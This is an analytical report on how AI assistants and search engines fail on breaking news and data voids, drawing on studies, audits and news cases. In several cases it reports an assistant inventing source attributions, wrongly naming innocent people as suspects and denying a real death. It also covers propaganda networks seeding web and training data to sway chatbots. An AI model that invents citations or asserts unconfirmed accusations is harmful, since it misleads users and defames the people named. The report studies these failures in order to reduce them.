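Making assistants search every time would not have prevented all of the false denials that Charlie Kirk had died. A gunman killed Kirk, a conservative activist, at a university in Utah on 10 September 2025. CBS News found a dozen posts from the following day in which Grok said he was alive. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) reports that Perplexity's automated account on X told a user that a post about the killing "contains some misinformation, as Charlie Kirk is still alive". Perplexity later removed the account.

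Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* describes a reply in which Grok acknowledged that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed Kirk's death, but still called it a meme. Grok had the right information and gave it too little weight. Its answers were also inconsistent, with Futurism describing how Grok conceded that official statements had confirmed the death, then later claimed again that Kirk was alive and the reports were satirical.

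Meanwhile Grok was falsely confirming who had done it. CBS News counted ten posts in which Grok named the wrong person before the authorities released the suspect's name. In one reply it cited "verified reports" from CNN, The New York Times and Fox News, but none of them had named the man, a 77-year-old retired banker who had been in Toronto at the time. Inventing sources like this is an error in writing the answer, and it is especially damaging because a careful user will look for exactly those outlets' names.

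Google's AI Overview identified another innocent man, the last person to ask Kirk a question before the shooting, as the person the FBI was looking for. Google told CBS News that its systems might have misinterpreted web content or missed context. That seems plausible, since accurate articles about the shooting could easily have mentioned both him and the search for the gunman, and the AI Overview may have wrongly connected the two.

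Within two days, Grok therefore gave too little weight to reports of the death and too much to claims about the suspect. It would be hard to correct both errors with one instruction about how much to believe.

A test made up mostly of false claims can make it seem rare for chatbots to deny true ones. From February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Google's Gemini about claims it was about to fact-check, then asked again after publishing its article. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Only four involved a chatbot denying something real, such as when Gemini 3.1 Pro said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated. But most claims Full Fact checks turn out to be false, so the chatbots had few chances to deny a true one, and a chatbot that called every claim false would have made few errors.

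Several chatbots had accepted a fake photograph of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane, but all of them corrected themselves in the second round of questions, after Full Fact's article was online. Other errors remained, and Grok made a new one while correcting itself. It had attributed an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact check, it withdrew the remark but denied that he was the mayor.

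OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through developer channels, which differ from the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, so the result is weak evidence of how Gemini would have answered before the fact checks existed.

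### What more scepticism would do

Making assistants harder to convince would prevent errors like the rabies story, but it would cause others. An assistant instructed to treat any startling claim about a head of state as probably false would have been right about Trump and wrong about Maduro. One that believed whatever its search results reported would have made the opposite mistake. The two stories look equally unlikely based on training data alone, but they differed in their sourcing. Several major news organisations had independently covered Maduro's capture, while the rabies story had one dubious page.

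Authoritative sources may not report a private person's death for days. Suppose users ask an assistant about 100 reported deaths, 80 of them real and 20 invented. At least one web page supports each report, but authoritative sources have so far confirmed only 30 of the real deaths and have not reported on the other 70 cases.

Of the 100 questions about whether someone has died, 30 concern confirmed deaths, 50 concern real deaths that no accountable source has confirmed yet, and 20 concern people who are alive. A credulous assistant answers "yes" to all 100. It makes no false denials but 70 false confirmations, because it states the 50 unconfirmed deaths as fact and declares the 20 living people dead. A sceptical assistant answers "yes" only to the 30 confirmed cases and "no" to the rest. It makes no false confirmations but denies 50 real deaths, so it misinforms 50 people about whether someone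 is alive, compared with 20 for the credulous assistant.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If 60 of the 70 unconfirmed reports were hoaxes, as might happen with rumours about film stars, the sceptical assistant would mislead far fewer people than the credulous one. Obituary spam mostly concerns real deaths, so answering "no" to every such report would usually be wrong. Both assistants do badly partly because they can only answer "yes" or "no". In all 70 unconfirmed cases, an assistant could truthfully reply that it had found no confirmation from anyone in a position to know.

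## How often do assistants get fresh news wrong, and at which step?

Reporters write about assistants' worst answers, so cases like Maduro's capture show how assistants fail but not how often. Measuring a rate requires asking a fixed set of questions and marking every answer. In studies that do this, the best assistants correctly answer more than nine in ten multiple-choice questions about the day's news when a reliable article is already online and the question is accurate. Accuracy falls steeply when the question contains a mistake. None of these studies covers the period before reliable sources exist.

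### When a reliable article is already online

For two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues collected the day's top articles from six regional BBC services, which publish in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to turn each service's articles into 25 questions a day, each with five possible answers. The questions were about small details, such as the time and place of a Lamborghini crash in Kanpur. Six assistants answered all of them with web search on.

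Gemini 3 Flash did best, getting about one answer in 22 wrong, while GPT-5 got about one in seven wrong. Flash also wrote the questions, and Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that its narrow lead over Grok 4 may therefore not show that it is more accurate. Overall accuracy is still impressive compared with 2022, when the best systems that could look things up scored roughly 60% on RealTimeQA, a similar test that started that year.

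All six assistants did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, while no other language averaged below 88.9%. They wrote fluent Hindi but often took their answers from English pages. For example, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, but GPT-5 answered 10%, a figure from an English-language industry site. Part of the gap arose because BBC Hindi carries more local news, which the assistants handled badly in every language. A death notice in a Hindi local paper would combine both problems.

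Multiple-choice tests also overstate assistants' accuracy in ordinary use, because people asking about the news don't usually supply a list of possible answers. On one day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues posed the same questions with and without the five options, and accuracy fell from 86.9% with them to about 71% without. The markers counted replies like "I could not find..." as wrong, along with false answers, so not all of the roughly 29% marked wrong would have misled anyone.

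### When the question contains a mistake

Someone who hears about a death second-hand may get the person, day or cause wrong. To test how assistants handle such errors, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions from the US and Canada set and gave each of four assistants 100 of the altered questions. They also added a sixth option, such as "none of the above".

The civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had just died at 84. One altered question stated that his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., had died at 84, and asked for the son's birth name. GPT-5 answered Jesse Louis Jackson Jr., cited Wikipedia, and didn't mention that the son was alive.

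The table combines figures from the paper and from the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026).

| Assistant | Correct on ordinary questions, all languages | Noticed the false premise | Correct on false-premise questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | 55% |
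| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5 scored 19%, barely above the 16.7% expected from random guessing among six options. Grok 4 had the highest score even though it detected the false premise in only 59% of cases. Suzgun and colleagues think Grok 4's searches often turned up the correct facts anyway. Claude detected far more of the false premises but scored much lower.

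The scoring may explain some of this. The correct choice in the Jackson question was "none of the above", so an assistant that realised the father had died and picked his birth name got no credit. Its explanation would still have told the user who had died. For questions about deaths, how often an assistant notices the mistake seems the more useful measure, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude did best on it.

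Suzgun and colleagues present these results as a stress test. They used subtle mistakes, all in English, and the test can't show how often such mistakes appear in real questions.

### When a government spreads the falsehood

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes an experiment with 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. NewsGuard gave the stories to the American public broadcaster. For each story, researchers wrote a neutral question about whether the events had happened and a leading one about why they had happened. In July 2026, they put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

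NPR counted an answer as a debunk if it started correctly, analysed the claim or its sources accurately somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots managed this about three-quarters of the time on average. NPR divided the rest into complete failures and "muddled" answers. In one of these, Meta AI credited the French magazine Le Point with a report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Le Point had published no such report. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

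NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, this time counting only complete failures to challenge the false story. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link among nine bad ones was enough to pass. Although this standard is lenient to search results, the chatbots still failed less often.

The AI summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo did worse than the search results below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. On questions like these, reading the links instead of the summary may leave someone better informed.

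Google objected that such queries are "rare" and don't represent normal use, and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. The rarity objection is reasonable if the aim is to estimate how often an average user is misled. Alyukov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about Russian propaganda, since a user has to ask something very specific about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards also have to fail.

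But data voids consist of rare queries, such as Tobias Wrenfield's name, and an average across all queries would hide them among millions of common ones. Google's objection is stronger against the leading questions, because NPR has no evidence of how many people ask them. Google could help settle this by publishing how often its summaries answer queries that have few reliable results.

Microsoft instead stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR sent it. This deals with those queries but not with future false stories.

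### Grooming or data voids?

Researchers disagree about why propaganda sites appear in assistants' answers. In March 2025, NewsGuard blamed "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with false articles so that AI models will absorb them in training or find them when they search. Its main example was the Pravda network, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

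*LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that NewsGuard's figure is misleading, and criticizes NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and lumping together answers that repeated a claim and answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test in April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They tested from Manchester and Bern, running each prompt four times per chatbot in each city because chatbots can answer the same prompt differently. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

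The argument for data voids depends on which prompts produced those links. Three prompts about famous claims that major news outlets had debunked produced none of the 34 links. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report and produced 14. The other five copied details from Pravda articles that were too obscure for anyone to have debunked, and produced 20. Alyukov and colleagues reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda links should have appeared for every kind of prompt, but they appeared only where Pravda had little competition.

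This is good evidence about retrieval but weaker evidence about training, because a model could absorb a false claim during training and repeat it without linking to anything. The test may also have come too early to detect an effect from training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 English-language Pravda articles in the November 2024 version of Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages that AI developers use as training data, and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects these articles to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but it counted pages without measuring their effect, and 40,000 pages are a tiny part of the archive.

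The two explanations also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Alyukov and colleagues point out that the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, so it doesn't seem to be targeting data voids. But anyone who publishes millions of articles will become the main source on many obscure subjects without trying to.

Other evidence suggests that a shortage of reliable sources makes errors more likely. Lawfare describes a test in which every leading chatbot except DeepSeek correctly identified the Bucha massacre, one of the most heavily reported events of the war in Ukraine, as a Russian atrocity. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, shows that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are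 scarce. NPR gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Newer models still have this problem. In July 2026, the British think tank Demos tested 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a pro-Russian outlet under EU sanctions. Euronews (2026) reports that Gemini and other models cited the outlet, including for a claim that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies into meat products.

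### Does the search fail, or the reading?

Suzgun and colleagues attribute 71.5% of the errors in their main test to retrieval. When an assistant found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer. By contrast, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* that the model had the information it needed in most of the failures they examined.

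They started with 144 questions whose answers change over time, taken from three existing tests. The questions are hard. The creators of the largest set had rewritten each one until leading models consistently failed it. With web search, GPT-5.4 did best, with 70.1% correct, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 64.6%. To trace each wrong answer to its cause, Hu and colleagues built an automated procedure:

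1. It checks whether the pages that the model retrieved contain the facts needed to answer. If they don't, another model judges whether the search queries were reasonable, which separates a badly worded search from a search engine that missed the page.
2. It gives the original model only the correct pages and asks the question again. If the answer is still wrong, the model has misread the evidence.
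3. If the answer is now right, it asks once more, with the correct pages mixed in among the others the model had retrieved. If the answer becomes wrong again, the other pages misled the model.

The second and third steps run even when the first finds a problem, so one error can count as both a search failure and a reading failure. Two PhD students checked 94 errors by hand and nearly always agreed with the procedure.

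Of GPT-5.4's failures, 88.9% involved a problem after retrieval and 27.8% involved a problem with the search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Together with the paper's significance tests, these percentages imply only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. Gemini was tested with OpenAI's search tool because Google's doesn't reveal which pages it returns, so the setup differed somewhat from the Gemini that the public uses.

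The results disagree partly because the questions differed. Most of Suzgun and colleagues' questions were about one detail in one recent article, so the main difficulty was finding that article. Hu and colleagues' questions often required combining facts from several pages. They also concerned facts that change, so outdated answers were still online alongside the current one.

The two teams also classified errors differently. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models assign each error to one category, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues count the 32.7% of errors in which an assistant relied on a related source as retrieval errors, but some of those assistants may also have retrieved the right figure.

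In one of Suzgun and colleagues' published examples, the BBC had reported that the Canadian television show *Heated Rivalry* cost less than C$5 million an episode, or US$3.6 million. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found two articles with the C$5 million figure and one that put the budget at "about $3.6 million". It answered C$3.6 million, apparently mistaking US dollars for Canadian ones. Suzgun and colleagues count this as a retrieval and grounding failure, but under Hu and colleagues' procedure it would be an error after retrieval. If every error in the 32.7% category belonged after retrieval, the share caused by searching would fall from 71.5% to 38.8%. The true share is probably between the two.

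Search quality still matters. GPT-5.4 got 70.1% right with OpenAI's search tool, but only 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. It got 48.6% right with no search, so the two weaker tools made it less accurate. Reading seems to become the main problem once a strong model has a good search tool.

Even an assistant that found the funeral home's notice for Wrenfield might also find a dozen spam obituaries and take his cause of death from the wrong page.

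### Recycled and invented pages

Hu and colleagues then tested which kinds of bad pages mislead a model. They gave models fixed collections of pages that always included the correct ones, along with up to 20 others. Some of the others were out of date, and some answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States when the user had asked about the world. The rest were old pages with a new date or copies of a correct page with the key name or number changed. These last two kinds had obviously suspicious web addresses, such as "totally-real-news.info", which the researchers showed in one version of the test and hid in another.

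The table gives results for GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model. The last column gives the results after a reasoning model judged every page and discarded those it considered irrelevant or unreliable.

| Pages added to the correct ones | Correct answers | Correct answers after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | Not applicable |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% | 52.8% |
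| The same types plus recycled and invented pages, addresses shown | 43.1% | 57.6% |
| The same mixture, addresses hidden | 34.0% | 43.1% |

Outdated pages did little harm, and neither their number nor the position of the correct page among them made a clear difference. This is probably because a model can usually handle outdated pages by trusting the newest page. That rule fails when someone puts a new date on an old story.

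The models relied heavily on dates and web addresses. When Hu and colleagues swapped the addresses of the correct and false pages, leaving the text unchanged, accuracy fell by 23.6 percentage points. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Real spam sites don't use addresses as obviously fake as "totally-real-news.info", so the version with hidden addresses may be closer to what an assistant faces after a death. However, a real assistant would see a plausible address rather than none.

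Of the three remedies tested, only filtering clearly helped against recycled and invented pages. It did about as well with Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Re-ranking the pages by relevance and date didn't reliably help, and neither did listing each page's claim, date and source before comparing them. Even with filtering, accuracy stayed well below the 70.8% that GPT-5.4-mini reached when given only correct pages.

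Hu and colleagues conclude that models can judge evidence better than they usually do, but need an explicit instruction to do it. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, has noticed something similar in his own everyday use of chatbots. He told NPR that asking a chatbot to look again at the evidence and its sources usually produces a better answer.

### Why the first hours are probably harder

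In most of these tests, there was a reliable source for the assistants to find. Suzgun and colleagues based every question on a published BBC article, and NewsGuard had written a fact check of every story in NPR's experiment. Hu and colleagues put a correct page in every collection, and the facts they tested mostly change over days or weeks. Alyukov and colleagues' obscure prompts come closest to a data void, but they concerned existing propaganda rather than events from the previous hour.

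Two wrong answers about the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 give some idea of what might happen sooner after an event. Several days after the shooting, GPT-5 answered that five children were among the nine dead, when the BBC had reported six. Gemini 3 Pro was given a question from the day after the attack about when a town councillor had learned that his wife was safe. It didn't find the answer, so it added the "more than two hours" that the school had been in lockdown to the time of the shooting and answered 3:30 pm. The councillor had heard nothing until after 5 pm. An assistant that fills gaps like this could also infer a cause of death for Wrenfield from the fact that he was in a car.

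Soon after news breaks, the correct answer is often that nobody knows yet, and these tests rarely give credit for saying so. Suzgun and colleagues' ordinary questions had no such option, and the largest of Hu and colleagues' three question sets gives "I don't know" no credit. Training an assistant to do well on such tests would teach it to guess. NewsGuard's audits point to the same risk. The share of false answers about the news rose from 18% to 35% between 2024 and 2025 as chatbots stopped declining questions, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

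Developers have also replaced most of the models in these studies. ChatGPT-4o and Grok-2 are several generations old, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two months before Suzgun and colleagues tested GPT-5. Hu and colleagues tested later models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also have successors now. The newest assistants would probably do better on the BBC questions, where a more thorough search can find the missing article, but no such article exists yet in the early window.

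## What have search engines and AI developers done about data voids so far?

Google has dealt with data voids mainly by placing notices above weak search results and trying to remove the spam that fills those voids. AI developers have published much less, mostly general instructions about uncertainty and events after a model's knowledge cutoff.

### Google's three notices

Google has announced three kinds of notice since 2020. Robertson and colleagues' names for them appear in the first column.

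| Notice | Announced | Trigger | Message to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low relevance | April 2020 | Google finds nothing that matches the query well | There aren't many, or any, great matches |
| Rapidly changing | June 2021 | A topic is developing fast and a range of sources hasn't covered it yet | The results are changing quickly, and reliable sources can take time |
| Low quality | August 2022 | Google's systems lack confidence in the results as a whole | There aren't many great results |

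In *Getting to great matches in Google Search*, Tucker (2020) announced the first notice for users in the United States. The notice comes with tips on rewording the search and, where possible, alternative searches. Tucker also suggested checking back later in case somebody had published the missing information.

The second notice is meant for the period just after news breaks. Google explained that the first information published about breaking news may not be the most reliable, and illustrated the notice with a search for a UFO filmed travelling at 106 mph. Android Police (2021) pointed out that the notice does not change the results themselves.

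When Google announced the third notice, it used the term "data voids" and stressed that the warning applied to the whole page of results, not to any single result. PhilSTAR Life's *Google updates search engine to warn you against unreliable content* (2022) dates the announcement to 11 August.

On Friday evening, before the spam arrived, a search for "Tobias Wrenfield obituary" would have been a good candidate for the low-relevance notice, because a staff list and a concert programme matched his name but not the word "obituary". In February 2024, a commenter on Slashdot (2024) pasted what appears to be this notice from a search for the obituary of "CowboyNeal". But obituary spam puts the exact words of the query in its titles, so the results would have matched the query closely once the spam appeared at 9 pm. The notice might then have disappeared even though the results had become worse.

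### How often the notices appear

Google didn't say in its announcements how often it shows the notices. To find out, Robertson and colleagues collected 1.4 million different queries that might lead to data voids. The queries came from social media posts, dated 2006 to 2023, that linked to a page of search results and so in effect invited readers to search for something. They used software to run every query on Google from a fixed location and save the first page of results, in three waves about five months apart.

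| | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any notice | 14,424 (1.0%) | 13,629 (0.9%) | 18,603 (1.3%) |
| Low relevance | 14,121 | 13,406 | 18,593 |
| Low quality | 301 (0.021%) | 221 (0.015%) | 0 |
| Rapidly changing | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The rapidly-changing notice appeared for only 14 queries, but we can't infer much from this about how often it appears after a real event. Most of the queries the researchers ran were already years old, and a notice about breaking news should be rare on old queries. The notice seems to have worked as intended for one of the 14, "biden zionist". It appeared ten days after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and was gone by the next wave.

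Six of the ten queries in September 2024, however, concerned a remark about Republican voters that Donald Trump supposedly made to People magazine in 1998. The supposed remark was not new, but renewed interest before the election may have changed the search results. Unstable results may trigger the notice as much as new events do.

The low-quality notice was more common when the results came from poorly rated sites and when the query contained words associated with conspiracy theories. It never appeared on a query that used a search operator, such as "site:", which restricts results to one website. A search for "covid vaccine detox" limited to Natural News, a site with the lowest quality score, showed no warning. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that Google may be respecting the choice of someone who types such a query. But a person who follows a link to the search from social media may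 not realise that someone else filtered the results.

### An unstable warning that disappeared

In June 2024, the researchers took the 301 queries that had received the low-quality notice in the first wave and ran them 73 more times, about four and a half hours apart. Forty queries showed the notice every time, 166 never showed it, 90 showed it only some of the time, and five returned no results. From one round to the next, an average of 3.2% of the queries with a notice lost it. Williams (2025), in *The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners*, gives the example of two searches, hours apart, for "vril lizard", a mythical creature that supposedly controls politicians' minds. Only one of the searches produced the notice.

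Robertson and colleagues tried to work out what triggered the notice for the 90 inconsistent queries. For 25 of them, the notice appeared exactly when one particular page was in the results. Combinations of up to three pages could account for 67 of the 90, leaving 23 unexplained.

Results were most stable for queries that always received the low-quality notice and least stable for those that never did. If the same pattern holds after a sudden event, the notice would be least dependable early on, when results change fastest. Google has a separate notice for that situation, but it appeared too rarely in the study to test its consistency.

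In August 2024 the low-quality notice stopped appearing. Williams writes that the team checked this on several computers in different US states and that Google had not announced a change. The data don't support the explanation that better search results had made the notice unnecessary. For queries that had received it in both of the first two waves, the average quality score of the sites in the results was 0.627 out of 1 in March and 0.619 in September.

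Google's *Reliable results on Search*, an undated help page, still describes the notice. The page may be out of date, or Google may still show the notice so rarely that 1.4 million queries didn't produce one. Google could also have brought it back since the last full wave in September 2024.

### Detecting the voids that Google didn't mark

Robertson and colleagues suspected that Google was missing many data voids, so they trained a small neural network to recognise them. Its examples were the 301 queries with a low-quality notice and 903 randomly chosen queries without one. It works as follows:

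1. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It does the same for each website, using up to ten page titles from that site in the search results.
3. It links every query to the websites on its results page, which produces a network.
4. It passes information along those links, so queries that lead to the same websites end up with similar representations.
5. It estimates how likely each query is to have a low-quality notice. The researchers counted a query as a data void if the estimate was at least 90%.

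On examples held back from training, the detector found 78% of the queries that had a notice, and 92% of the queries it flagged had one. A model given only the query text found 57%, so the results page contains useful information that the query lacks.

Across the three waves, the detector flagged between 0.44% and 1.16% of queries. In the two waves when Google was still showing the notice, the detector flagged 29 and 58 times as many queries as received it. Assuming five billion daily searches, the researchers extrapolate to 38.5 million data voids a day on Google, but they note that their queries don't represent what people search for.

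The figures of 29 and 58 could be much too high. A quarter of the detector's examples had a notice, compared with about one in 5,000 of all the queries in the first wave. Its reported scores imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 2% of the test queries without a notice. The 90% threshold should reduce these errors, but the detector flagged only about 1% of all queries, so much of the total could be false alarms even if the error rate was low. Two people checked the top 20 predictions of each model the team had built, which doesn't show how accurate the thousands of less confident predictions were.

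A simpler method, which counts a results page as a data void if its sites have an average quality score of 0.5 or less, gave a similar total of 0.63% to 0.83% of queries. This supports the claim that Google missed many weak pages. However, fewer than one in five of the pages where Google placed the notice met that definition, so the two methods often flag different pages.

An assistant would need little compute to run a detector like this. The network has about a million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model, and it needs only the query, the names of the sites and their page titles. The assistant has all of these as soon as it searches. If the detector gave a warning, the assistant could search again or answer more cautiously.

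This detector would probably miss Wrenfield's case. It was trained on queries about topics such as vaccines and conspiracies, which don't resemble a music teacher's name followed by "obituary". It also ignores any website that appears only once in the data, which would often exclude a site registered that morning. Its training used examples of the low-quality notice because the 14 examples of the rapidly-changing notice were far too few.

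A detector for the early window would need search results collected repeatedly in the hours after known deaths and attacks, along with the time of the first authoritative account. Useful signals might include the age of the oldest matching page, whether all the pages repeat the same post, and a sudden rise in searches. Khan used such a rise to learn of Matteo Sachman's death. Google can see these rises directly, but an assistant that gets its results from another company's search engine may not have access to them.

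### Google's measures against obituary spam

Google publicly acknowledged the problem of obituary spam in November 2023. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Actively Working On Fixing Obituary Spam Problem* (2023), a user complained that searching for obituaries revealed "every gross SEO tactic in play today" (SEO is the practice of raising a site's search ranking). Danny Sullivan, who handled Google's public communication about search, agreed and said the company was looking for ways to improve.

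Google introduced new spam rules on 5 March 2024. Its *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) names obituary spam as one of their targets, and *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines three new kinds of spam. Scaled content abuse means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, with little or no value to readers. Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address to exploit its old reputation. Site reputation abuse, which Google began to penalise that May, means using a respected site's standing to promote someone else's poor pages. Google can rank offending sites lower or remove them from its results.

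Scaled content abuse is the Google rule that best fits obituary spam. Google's earlier rule covered automatically generated pages, so people could dispute whether a person or a program had written them. The new rule applies either way, so Google doesn't have to prove that Khan used a language model. The rule on expired domains doesn't apply when a company like Brown Brothers Media buys a news site that is still running, so Google would have to treat that site's output as scaled content abuse instead.

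The evidence that these rules worked comes mostly from Google. In April 2024, it reported that search results contained 45% less "low-quality, unoriginal content", more than the 40% reduction it had expected. But that figure covers every subject and includes the effect of changes since 2022. A Google spokesperson told CNN that the new policies had "significantly reduced" obituary spam. Karimi found that most of the fake obituaries of Deborah Vankin and Brian Vastag had disappeared from search results by late March. But these obituaries were two or three months old by then, and spam obituaries usually fade from the results within days anyway.

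A year later, CNET's reporter searched for people who had recently died, adding "death" or "obituary" to their names, and the top results were always AI obituary sites. Google replied that its systems had already detected and removed many of the examples. Even if so, that doesn't help someone who searched on the first day. Operators can also move faster than enforcement. The reporter found one site at deltademocrattimes.space, and the next day the address led to pop-ups that crashed the browser.

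Robertson and colleagues' data offer only indirect evidence. Between October 2023 and September 2024, the average quality score of the sites in their results barely changed, rising from 0.783 to 0.792. The number of results from unreliable domains fell by more than half, from 7,574 to 3,413, though total results also fell by about a quarter. Few of their queries would have concerned recent deaths. None of these sources reports a direct test, which would have sampled newly dead people before and after March 2024 and counted the spam on the first page of results each day for a week.

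Some companies have tried to make obituary spam harder to produce or less profitable. The computer scientist Robert Wahl asked Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot to write an obituary of him, and all three refused because they couldn't find any other examples. He told CNET that the developers had added safeguards against the scam. But a rule that blocks requests only when there are no other examples would stop working once the first fake obituary was online. It also wouldn't stop a spammer who pastes in a Facebook post and asks for a rewrite.

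Advertising companies have acted when journalists told them about particular sites. When Check My Ads contacted ten advertising exchanges about SarkariExam.com, only Google and TripleLift replied. TripleLift said it was blocking the site and promised to state explicitly that its rules forbid spam obituaries. Google said it had taken "appropriate action" but would not say whether the sites had broken its rules. The obituaries then disappeared from both sites in the investigation. This probably did the operators some harm, but they could easily start again at another address.

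### Rules for AI answers

Google had a version of the false-premise problem before it launched AI Overviews, in its featured snippets, which are short extracts shown above the links as a direct answer. For the question "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", Google had shown the correct date of the assassination, which seemed to accept that Snoopy did it. In the August 2022 announcement, Google reported that it had trained its systems to recognise such questions better and showed 40% fewer snippets for them. "When did Trump die of rabies" has the same form, and the simplest remedy is again to show the links without an answer above them.

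The same announcement describes a consensus check, which compares a snippet's main claim with other high-quality sources. This works well for a question such as how long sunlight takes to reach the earth, but soon after a death there may be no high-quality sources to compare. If the check also counted low-quality sites, copied obituaries would pass it.

In May 2024, after AI Overviews had recommended putting glue on pizza, Google wrote that it aimed not to show them for hard news, where freshness and accuracy matter. It didn't define hard news or say how soon after an event an Overview might appear. The aim clearly wasn't working as a firm rule by the following year, when AI Overviews covered the search for Charlie Kirk's killer, which was plainly hard news. They also covered Jacklyn Bezos's funeral, though that might count as celebrity news. Meta had gone further in July 2024 by having its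 assistant decline questions about the shooting of Donald Trump.

Google has since extended its spam policy to cover attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026 and notes that it applies existing rules instead of adding new ones. The change gives Google a clear basis for penalising a page like the one about Trump and rabies, but only once someone has recognised the page as a hoax.

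OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The first version, from May 2024, ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, ChatGPT's reply that Maduro's capture "didn't happen" was the worst kind. But the ranking can't prevent such an error if the model fails to detect that its answer might be wrong.

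Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, which are the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. In versions from 2025, Anthropic told Claude not to agree with or deny claims about events after its knowledge cutoff when web search was off, because it couldn't verify them. This directly addresses the false denials about Maduro, but not cases where search is on and finds only bad pages. A rule for those cases would naturally belong in the detailed instructions for using the search tool, which Anthropic left out of the prompts it published that year.

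xAI, which makes Grok, began publishing its prompts in May 2025. An early version for Grok's replies on X told it to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. That could be a harmful instruction in the first hours after a killing, when a news outlet that has called the police is often the best source available. Grok did discount reports from several outlets that Kirk was dead, but xAI had revised its prompts by then, and nobody has shown that this wording caused the error.

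DuckDuckGo's help page for Search Assist contains no rule for breaking news. Users can choose how often the AI answers appear, from "often" to "never", but the setting applies to every subject, so a user can't choose AI answers about recipes and only links about deaths.

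## When should an assistant decline to answer?

When an assistant detects a data void, its simplest response is to abstain, which means declining to answer all or part of the question.

The case for declining to answer is strongest when someone asks who committed a crime. Until the authorities named a suspect in the killing of Charlie Kirk, searching could not have produced the right name, so Grok could only repeat somebody's guess, which accused an innocent man. A user who got no name would have lost very little, because the authorities would eventually announce one, but the man Grok accused had no way to reach everyone who had read the answer to correct it.

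A wrong name does more harm when it comes from an assistant, because the assistant can give the same one to everyone, and friends who compare notes may think they have confirmed it. People who read a dozen dubious websites will at least see different names. Declining is also easier than answering, because the assistant only has to notice that no authoritative source has named anyone, rather than work out which pages are trustworthy.

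The main objection to declining is that people who get no answer still want one, and some will read the pages the assistant distrusted, with no help in judging them.

### How sure the assistant needs to be

Suppose that one claim has better support than its rivals. Whether the assistant should state it depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the claim is true.
- *b* is the benefit of a right answer.
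- *c* is the cost of a wrong answer, including harm to the person it concerns.
- *V* is the value of a refusal to the user. It is positive if people who get no answer tend to find the truth elsewhere, and negative if they tend to end up misled.

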